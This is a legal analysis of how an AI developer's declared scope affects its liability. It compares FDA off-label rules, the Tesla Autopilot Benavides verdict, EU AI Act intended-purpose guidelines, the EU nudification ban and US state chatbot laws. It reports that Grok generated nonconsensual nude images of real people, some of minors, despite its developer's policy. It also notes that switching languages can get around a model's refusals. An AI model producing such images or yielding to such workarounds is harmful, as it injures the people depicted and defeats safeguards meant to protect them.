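A drug maker can have duties about a use it never intended. Under 21 CFR 201.57, which governs prescription drug labels, the FDA may require a specific warning about an unapproved use, but only if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way and doing so carries a clinically significant risk.

The FDA approved antipsychotic drugs for illnesses such as schizophrenia, but doctors also gave them to agitated elderly people with dementia. The agency reviewed 17 trials and found that patients on the drugs were 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to die as those on a placebo. In a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5% of the treated patients died, compared with about 2.6% of those on a placebo. In 2005 the FDA told the makers of the newer antipsychotics to put this in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and in 2008 it extended the requirement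 to the older ones. Doctors may still prescribe the drugs to these patients, but the box also states that they are not approved for this use.

Meta's scope clause corresponds to the box's statement about approval. To match the rest of the box, Meta would have to state what share of harmful requests the model answered in Swahili and in English. The drug rule applies only where use is common, so it wouldn't require such a warning for every language.

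The rule has a weakness that would matter for AI too. It allows the FDA to act but doesn't require it to, and the agency needs evidence first. Doctors had been giving antipsychotics to people with dementia for decades before the boxed warning.

Injured patients can sometimes win damages from a manufacturer without waiting for the FDA to act. In *Proctor v. Davis* (1997), an Illinois appeals court upheld a verdict against Upjohn, the maker of the steroid Depo-Medrol, but reduced the punitive damages. Eye doctors had been injecting the drug near the eye, a use the FDA had not approved. Meyer Proctor's doctor accidentally injected it into the eyeball, and Proctor lost the sight in that eye. The court held that Upjohn should have warned doctors about the dangers it knew this use posed.

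Upjohn had also helped doctors who were trying the injections, so *Proctor* is stronger authority against a developer that encourages an unlisted use than against one that only hears about it. The case also concerns warnings to doctors. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, a drug maker satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know.

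### When the label contradicts the sale

Some laboratory products carry the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." A company can sell them without the FDA review that a diagnostic test may need, so it has a reason to use the label even when its customers are treating patients. In guidance issued in November 2013, the FDA said it would consider all the circumstances of the sale. Advertising the product's clinical performance would count as evidence that it was intended for diagnosis, despite the label. So would seeking business from clinical laboratories or giving them specialized technical help, such as help validating a test for patients.

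In a 2011 draft, the FDA told makers to stop selling research products to laboratories that they knew were using them on patients, but it dropped that advice from the final version. As with off-label drugs, the FDA was willing to act on what a maker did, but not to hold it responsible just for knowing how its product was used.

The guidance is not binding, but courts have reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Dessart* (2016), summarized in the Federal Register, a man sold the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs on a website that described them as "for research only". The trial judge told the jurors they did not have to accept such statements if other evidence contradicted them, and they convicted him on all 23 counts. In an earlier case, a company claimed it did not intend its surgeons' gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for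 medical use, and the court found the gloves were medical devices.

Some AI developers also release models for research only. Suppose a developer labels a medical model this way, then sends engineers to connect it to a hospital chain's patient records and check its accuracy on patients. Under the FDA's reasoning, the label would carry very little weight. It would carry much more if a clinic unknown to the developer downloaded the model and used it on patients.

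If a company includes a function in a medical device's software but locks it, the FDA may leave that function out of its review. The company needs any necessary clearance before it unlocks the function. Tesla had no comparable lock on Autopilot, although its cars could distinguish between types of road.

### Autopilot on Card Sound Road

Autopilot in the 2019 Model S combined cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead and a steering function, Autosteer, that kept the car in its lane. The driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) quotes the owner's manual, which described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". The manual told drivers not to use it on city streets or where there might be pedestrians.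 Engineers call the conditions for which they design such a system its operational design domain, the driving equivalent of a declared scope.

Drivers could still use Autopilot on a two-lane county road, where the cruise control capped the speed at 45 miles per hour. The cap matters for the comparison with AI because it required the car to distinguish highways from other roads. Tesla used that information to limit the car's speed but not to block Autopilot.

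On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a poorly lit rural road where pedestrians were common. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed cap and sped the car up to 62 miles per hour, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither braked nor sounded an alarm. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

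McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He also testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. In his three months with the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often turned it back on by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use.

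In 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions for which they were designed. The NTSB can't issue rules. According to the court's order, Tesla did not respond. Tesla contends that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does regulate cars, ultimately rejected the NTSB's recommendations.

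NHTSA's own investigation, however, found that Autopilot did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention and used it appropriately, and that its name could lead people to trust it too much. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling about two million cars for a software update. The update strengthened the warnings and could suspend drivers' use of Autosteer if they repeatedly misused it, but it did not restrict Autopilot to the roads Tesla had designed it for, which is known as geofencing. NHTSA then opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

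Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, testified before trial that the recall update would "probably" have prevented McGee's crash by suspending him that day. If she is right, a rule based on McGee's record of inattention might have prevented the crash without limiting which roads the system could be used on. That is partly why it is hard to tell from this case how much geofencing alone would have achieved.

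### What the judge and jury decided

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but sent the claims of defective design and failure to warn to a jury.

Tesla argued that, under engineering guidance, the driver alone was responsible for deciding where to use such a system, and that a maker need not design a car to stop people from being irresponsible. The plaintiffs replied that General Motors already had a system, Super Cruise, that would not operate outside its intended roads. Bloom held that a jury could find Tesla's design unreasonably dangerous because it made drivers more likely to rely on Autopilot where Tesla knew the system was unlikely to succeed.

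On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom, like the judges in *Lebouef*, considered a more specific danger, and asked whether people would recognize the risk of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is only 7%, but it is a high rate for a mistake about whether they need to steer.

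Bloom also cited Florida decisions under which a maker may have to warn of a product's dangers even when people use it for an unintended purpose. She noted that bystanders in Florida regularly bring failure-to-warn claims even though the warning would have gone to somebody else. The customer in Nairobi would want to argue similarly that Meta should have warned the company.

Failure-to-warn claims are harder to win because people often don't read warnings. In Florida, a plaintiff usually can't blame an inadequate warning that the user never read, unless the inadequacy is what kept the user from reading it. The plaintiffs suing Tesla argued that it had made its manual hard to reach by putting it only on the car's touchscreen. A limit stated in a model card is open to the same criticism, because most users of a finished product never see the card.

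The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was causation. Their experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent and that he would have paid more attention without it. Bloom found this plausible enough to go to a jury, a lower standard than finding it true.

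In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the two victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. That share included $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

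It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver with McGee's share of the blame would have collected nothing in most states, though California would let him recover a third of his losses. People who sue over advice a chatbot gave them are in the same position as the driver, so whether they get anything could depend on where they sue.

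According to the same article, the plaintiffs' two major theories of design defect were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to its intended roads and that it didn't monitor drivers adequately. The article infers that the jury agreed with both. That seems right, but if so, we can't tell from the verdict whether the lack of a road limit would have been enough without the 23 lockouts and Musk's promises. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defense law firm's analysis, emphasizes the marketing and the risk of punitive damages when a company seems to overpromise.

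### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, mainly argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, that geofencing was not industry custom then, and that ordinary buyers would not have expected it. Florida law does require juries to judge a design by the technology of its time. But Super Cruise shows that geofencing was feasible before McGee bought his car, even if it was uncommon.

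The Chamber also warns that extra safety features can create new risks. It gives the example of automatic braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by stopping a car for a hazard that isn't there. This is a fair point about braking, which the plaintiffs also said was missing. It is less persuasive about geofencing, because a driver who can't turn on Autopilot still has an ordinary car. The Chamber argues more generally that makers will hold back useful technology if juries punish them for not adding more of it. Some might, but they could also comply by restricting the product to limits they had already written down.

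The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury mainly blamed the driver. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a case over another fatal Autopilot crash, a Florida appeals court refused to let the driver's widow seek punitive damages.

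The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Electrek also reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the "net" compensatory damages. The $200 million award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but only about 1.6 times the total. If the cap applies to Tesla's share, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the whole judgment to about $170 million.

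### Which parts of the comparisons hold for AI

The most important difference from medicine is the doctor, who examines the patient, can read the label, and can lose her license for a reckless prescription. People who ask a chatbot about their pills often have nobody in that role. The Nairobi company stands between Meta and the customer but doesn't review each answer before the customer sees it. A specific warning about Swahili would help the company decide whether to launch the service, but not tell whether a particular answer was dangerous.

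The FDA's device rules make a similar distinction. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines adequate directions as those that let a layperson use a device safely for its intended purposes. Prescription devices can be exempt because a professional supervises their use. A public chatbot is more like the devices that people use on their own, and few people could use a model card as directions.

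Approval is the other big difference. Before a doctor prescribes a drug off-label, the FDA has usually reviewed trials showing that it is safe and effective for at least one use. Llama 4 had no comparable approval for English or any other language on Meta's list. A developer that claimed the drug maker's protection for merely knowing about off-label use would benefit from a system whose requirements it had never met.

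An AI developer would also have a weaker excuse for not investigating unlisted uses. A company that wants to add a disease to a drug's label may need years of trials, while a developer could run a few hundred test requests in Swahili within weeks. But a general-purpose model has far more unlisted uses than any drug. This makes the test in 21 CFR 201.57 attractive for AI, since it would limit a developer's duty to warn to uses that are both common and dangerous.

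The comparison with Autopilot fits limits on language better than limits on purpose. Software can identify the language of a few sentences quite reliably, although it has more trouble with very short messages, mixed languages and closely related ones such as Cantonese and Mandarin. A developer that declares Swahili out of scope but lets its hosted model answer in Swahili without warning is in a position somewhat like Tesla's, because the system can detect when use crosses the limit and the company has chosen not to act on it.

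A user's purpose is much harder to detect than the language of a message. A question about reducing a dose of lamotrigine might come from a patient, a nurse or a novelist, and the words could be identical. The model can identify the subject as medicine, but it can't reliably determine whether a professional will check the answer. A jury should be slower to blame a developer for missing the user's purpose than for ignoring the language of the message. That excuse weakens if the user keeps describing her own symptoms over a long conversation, much as Tesla's excuse weakened after McGee's first few lockouts.

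Tesla also stayed connected to its cars, so it could see how McGee was driving and send him new software. OpenAI has similar control over ChatGPT. Meta doesn't control downloaded copies of Llama 4, so the fair comparison there is with what Meta could have built in or written down before release.

Refusing to work can also harm the user more than it would have harmed McGee. Without Autopilot, he would have driven the last few miles home himself. Someone who speaks only Swahili may have no other source of help as good as the chatbot, even if its safety training is worse in Swahili than in English. A court that weighs risks against benefits could reasonably accept letting the chatbot answer in Swahili but not letting Autopilot run on Card Sound Road, especially if the chatbot's developer had given a clear warning. The court would have less reason to excuse a developer that gave no warning, because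 a warning in Swahili would leave the user with almost all of the chatbot's benefit.

The legal risk *Benavides* poses to developers depends on how the Eleventh Circuit rules. If the court only cuts the punitive damages, plaintiffs will still be able to cite the case against any company that documents a limit, can detect when a user crosses it, and does nothing. If it holds that Florida law never required Tesla to enforce its own limits, developers will have a strong new argument, although the ruling would only be a federal court's interpretation of one state's law.

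## Finding the intended purpose under the EU AI Act

Courts in liability cases consider a developer's declared scope after someone has been hurt. The scope matters earlier under the EU AI Act, because many of a developer's duties depend on how it intends its system to be used. Both the developer's terms and its advertising count in determining that intended purpose. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed treating some broadly marketed assistants as intended for any sensitive use that the developer doesn't consistently exclude. The intended purpose matters much less in two other parts of the Act, one covering the most capable models and the other covering systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

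### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the finished products people use, and for general-purpose models such as Llama 4. A system's provider is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, in the Act's narrower sense, is anyone who uses the system in their work. An employer in Lyon that uses ChatGPT is a deployer, while a company that builds a chat service on Llama 4 and sells it in the EU is the provider of that service.

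Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which its provider intends it, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for this purpose comes from what the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation, not from a customer's own plans.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The term does not imply blame. If a provider intends its health chatbot only for English and German, a patient who writes to it in Polish is misusing it in this sense.

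These definitions come from product safety law and work well for a product with one job. The maker of software that reads adults' chest X-rays can say who should use it and on which images, and can foresee that some hospital will use it on a child. An honest description of a general assistant's purpose, however, would be something like "helping with whatever people ask", which covers both writing a poem and ranking job applicants. Under that description, almost no use would count as misuse. If the provider instead narrows the purpose with a list of exclusions, the effect depends on how much weight the authorities give the list.

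### What a high-risk classification requires

A system's intended purpose matters because the Act's heaviest duties for lawful systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The Act exempts some minor uses in these areas, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people, which include most software that ranks applicants.

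Annex III lists high-risk uses, so leaving a language off the supported list doesn't affect a system's classification. General health advice isn't one of the uses in Annex III, although some medical software is high-risk as a regulated product.

The provider of a high-risk system must control the quality of its training and test data, document the system, keep logs, design it for human oversight, and show that it is accurate and secure. The provider must also have a quality management system and assess whether the system complies with the rules before selling it. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

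Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must evaluate the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform deployers. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information.

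Suppose a provider sells recruitment software for CVs in English and German. Some applicants will send theirs in Polish, so the provider has to work out what the software would do with them. If it would score them unfairly low, declaring Polish out of scope would not be enough, and the provider might have the software set those CVs aside for a person to read.

However, Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that keeps its system out of that category has no general duty under the Act to plan for foreseeable misuse. A provider that successfully excludes hiring from the intended purpose would therefore have no such duty to consider what happens when employers use the system for hiring anyway.

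### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. To help both, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. Paragraph 12 covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems.

The paragraph lists the documents that count in determining the intended purpose: instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Article 3(12) doesn't expressly mention contracts, terms or usage policies. Adding them helps providers, who usually put their exclusions there, but an authority would read them together with everything else.

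If these materials present a system as broadly applicable, and don't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would consider those uses part of its intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk. The Commission singles out uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively promotes that use. The Commission wants providers to describe limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all their materials.

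A provider that advertises an assistant for everything and never mentions hiring would therefore be worse off than one that consistently excludes hiring. That is a bold reading of Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies. The best defense of this reading is that a provider that advertises an assistant for every use has specified hiring as one of those uses.

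The Commission also needs to clarify how foreseeability affects the intended purpose. In paragraph 10 it notes that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but in paragraph 12 it treats the foreseeability of a use as a reason to place it inside. The two paragraphs are compatible if a foreseeable use counts as misuse only when the provider has consistently excluded it. An employer who ranks applicants with an assistant would then be misusing it if the provider had excluded hiring throughout its materials. Otherwise, the employer would be using it as intended. The Commission should state this rule explicitly.

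### One assistant, three marketing campaigns

Suppose a company sells an office assistant in the EU under terms that forbid using it to screen job applicants. If someone gives the assistant a folder of CVs, it will rank them. The table shows how the assistant's classification might depend on how the company markets it.

| Marketing | How the exclusion fits | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
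| "Drafts, translates and summarizes your documents." The sales page and help pages repeat the ban on screening applicants. | All the documents agree | Not high-risk because of hiring |
| "One assistant for every task in your company." Only the terms mention hiring. | One line in the terms against a promise of everything | Probably high-risk |
| "Fill vacancies faster." A demonstration for personnel departments ranks 200 CVs. | The demonstration contradicts the terms | High-risk |

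The demonstration with 200 CVs would be an easy case even without the guidelines, because the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) includes promotional material. The company would have to either meet the high-risk requirements or withdraw the demonstration and stop promoting the assistant for hiring.

The promise of "every task" is harder to judge. The company can argue that it excluded the use in a document that the Commission lists. An authority can answer that an exclusion in only one of six documents is not consistent. The authority's argument is stronger, because the Commission wants a provider's materials to be consistent, but a court might hesitate to impose such heavy duties because of an advertising slogan.

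The company could probably solve its problem by copying the exclusion to its sales and help pages. This takes almost no effort, which is a weakness of the paragraph, since the assistant would still rank CVs for anyone who asked. But the employer in Lyon could no longer believe that the company vouched for such use, and if it used the assistant for a high-risk purpose, it could take on a provider's duties itself under Article 25.

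OpenAI's approach to medical questions has a similar mismatch. It has a rule against tailored advice, but its product personalizes its answers. Paragraph 12 would matter there only for a medical use that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients.

### The dispute over foreseeable uses

Business groups think the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, as Borak reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, argued this in detail in a September paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses. Its main objection is that a general-purpose system can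 by nature serve many purposes, so no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA thinks the draft would classify systems by what they can do instead of their intended purpose.

BSA overstates what the paragraph requires. The Commission wrote about materials that limit or exclude uses, and a provider can exclude a use in its materials without being able to prevent it. But BSA would be right if an authority read the disputed sentence as sufficient by itself, which it could. A capable assistant can attempt many of the uses in Annex III, and somebody will foreseeably try them once it is popular, so the sentence would hardly distinguish between such assistants.

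Deleting it might change less than BSA hopes, because the Commission would still have the rule about broad presentation without consistent limits, which covers the assistant for "every task". Under a better amendment, a foreseeable use would count as intended only if the provider had not consistently excluded it.

The trade group BSA's response to the consultation in July, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), goes further, arguing that any downstream business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use changes the system's purpose by doing so and should be responsible for the result. The original provider may have no control over that use and may not even see it.

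The argument that the user changes a general-purpose system's purpose by putting it to a high-risk use has some merit. The employer in Lyon decides to rank applicants by machine, knows what the job involves and can check whether the rankings are sensible. But Article 3(12) ties the purpose to what the provider specifies, so a user can depart from it but can't define it. If every high-risk use were a change of purpose, no general-purpose system could be high-risk when its provider sold it. The company with the 200-CV demonstration and the company that excluded hiring everywhere would then both avoid the provider's obligations for high-risk systems.

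The point about visibility is also much stronger for downloaded models than for hosted assistants. A request to rank a folder of CVs is easier to recognize than most forbidden purposes. A provider that is serious about excluding recruitment could drop the hiring templates, instruct its sales staff, train the assistant to decline such requests and close the accounts of persistent offenders. These measures would miss some cases and annoy some users with minor requests, such as a shop owner who only wanted two applications summarized. If the provider rejects them because it wants the recruitment business, it seems fair that it should also accept the duties that come with recruitment.

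BSA reasonably asks for examples of sufficient contractual limits. The general part of the draft gives none, so a company choosing its wording now has to guess.

Providers could exclude all Annex III uses in every document and keep selling to the same customers. The 2026 amendments to the Act give them another reason to do so, because a provider that clearly rules out high-risk conversion of its system need not help a company that converts it. Paragraph 12 focuses on presentation and doesn't mention what customers do with the system. The FDA, by contrast, treats a drug maker's knowledge of off-label use as one piece of evidence about intent. If a provider's own statistics showed that a fifth of its business customers were screening applicants, an authority should consider those statistics as well as the brochures.

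### No final guidelines yet, and later deadlines

The Act called for these guidelines by February 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, but the Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December, so paragraph 12 remains a proposal. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The delay matters less because the EU has also postponed the duties. The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for high-risk systems covered by product legislation from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027.

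Lawmakers justified the postponement partly by the lack of technical standards that tell companies how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

If the employer in Lyon rejects an applicant next month, the applicant would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. Systems already on the market before a cutoff date get a further grace period, which ends when their design changes significantly. An assistant may lose this grace period soon if its provider replaces the underlying model every few months.

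### Duties that depend on what a model can do

BSA's objection to a capability test would not work against the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. The strictest rules for models apply to those with systemic risk, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models to this group.

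The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026. The duties apply even if the provider declares that its model is only for office work.

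Some widely used models fall below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold. The estimate is rough, and Meta also used a much larger model in developing the Llama 4 family, so the figure regulators would count could be higher.

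Providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source models, must still document the tasks they intend a model to perform and any acceptable-use policy. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these rules, was published in July 2025. It includes a form for this documentation, on which a provider can list either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones.

For models with systemic risk, the Code covers much more than declared uses. Signatories describe a model's capabilities, its behavioral tendencies, the tools it can operate, and how people have used it and are likely to use it. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Their tests should draw out the model's abilities as effectively as a realistic malicious user could. Such a user won't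 keep to the supported languages, so testing only in English could miss dangerous abilities.

Signatories also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that risk management works. A provider can't assign any of these roles to its users.

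The Code doesn't bind companies that don't sign it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it. Signing also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

These systemic-risk rules concern large-scale harm. If a model with systemic risk would explain in Swahili how to make a nerve agent, its provider must address that risk, whatever languages the model card lists. The rules probably would not protect an individual patient who got dangerous dosing advice from the same model in Swahili.

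### Grok and the ban on intimate images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its AI assistant, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to undress them. They generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, and caused an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). X eventually blocked such edits. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss, lists formal investigations into sexualized AI images by the Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority.

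Grok's developer, xAI, already had an acceptable-use policy that forbade pornographic depictions of real people. The policy put such images outside Grok's declared scope, but Grok still produced them.

The EU was then amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a ban on such systems during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not included one. The adopted law refers only to the widespread use of systems that generate such material and doesn't name Grok, but the timing makes the scandal's influence fairly clear.

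The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans providers from marketing an AI system if its intended purpose is to generate certain sexual material. This material includes child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers "nudify" apps, which providers sell for undressing people in photographs.

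The ban also covers a system without that intended purpose if its design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarizes this ground as marketing a system without reasonable safety measures. That is accurate but omits the condition that the outcome must be foreseeable and reproducible, which protects a provider whose system produces one such image by chance.

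A ban based only on purpose would probably not have covered Grok, because it is a general assistant and its developer's policy prohibited these images. The ban on systems that lack safeguards would probably have covered it, because users could repeatedly get the images with ordinary requests.

Parliament and the Council list usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. But the ban requires technical measures as well as other safeguards, so a restriction in the terms of use could not be enough by itself. The measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

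The prohibition is narrower for deployers, applying only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A photographer who uses a badly protected image generator to retouch landscapes does not break the rule, although the generator's provider might.

In April 2026, while lawmakers were still negotiating, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems, as long as the providers take appropriate measures and the systems don't explicitly facilitate sexualized deepfakes. The adopted text gives providers some of this protection. A system with reasonable and adequate safeguards falls outside the ban, but the safeguards must account for workarounds that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider's duties regarding later misuse depend partly on how it released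 the system, for instance as open source.

Switching languages to get around a refusal is a foreseeable form of misuse. Suppose an image generator refuses a request in English to undress someone but complies with the same request in Lithuanian. Users can exploit this gap without modifying the system, and researchers have reported similar gaps in language models since 2023. The provider would have a hard time defending the gap, even if it had listed only English as a supported language.

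A similar rule would be difficult to write for most other harms. Nonconsensual intimate images of real people have almost no legitimate use, and a filter can recognize nudity even if it can't verify consent. But a ranking of job applicants may be lawful and fair, so a regulator has to look beyond the output to the purpose or context.

The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, but 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times.

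## Checking US state laws and consumer protection rules

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, so a developer that offers a model there has to check each state's laws. Some of these laws apply because of what a chatbot can do or appears to do, regardless of what the developer's terms exclude. Others depend on the use that the developer declared, advertised or agreed to. States also have older laws against deceptive business practices, and nine states have sued OpenAI over what it told the public about ChatGPT's safety.

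To compare the laws, suppose a company offers a general assistant to the public in every state. The company's terms forbid using the assistant for therapy, but it advertises the product as "someone to talk to at 2 a.m." A woman with depression writes to the assistant most nights. It stores what she wrote in earlier conversations, sends comforting replies, and suggests exercises like those a therapist might assign.

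### Laws that look at ability or appearance

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The invented assistant very likely meets this definition, which doesn't mention what the developer wanted the chatbot to do. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that purpose is not the deciding factor for a chatbot outside the law's exemptions, and VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warn in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition is broad.

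One exemption covers a bot "used only for" customer service, productivity and a few other business purposes. Under a literal reading, an office assistant loses this exemption once employees start confiding in it. A court might instead look at how the company offers the product, but even then a general assistant wouldn't count as a productivity tool just because the company bans its use for therapy.

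The duties are fairly modest. The operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to Californians, must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish its details, and refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. It must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and every three hours it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

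Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, defines a mental health chatbot partly by what people would believe about it. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), the term covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those a person would have with a licensed therapist and that "a supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe" can provide therapy or help manage or treat a mental health condition.

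The company's terms resolve only the part about what the supplier represents. They could also affect what a reasonable person believes, but only if she is likely to see them, and a notice on the chat screen would have more effect. The 2 a.m. slogan alone probably doesn't suggest treatment. But if the assistant tells the woman that it can help her manage her depression, she has good reason to believe it.

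A company that doesn't realize the Utah law covers it could quickly break that law. The law bars the supplier from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, with a few exceptions, such as for contractors the chatbot needs to work. The supplier must also disclose that the chatbot is AI before anyone uses it. The state can fine the supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

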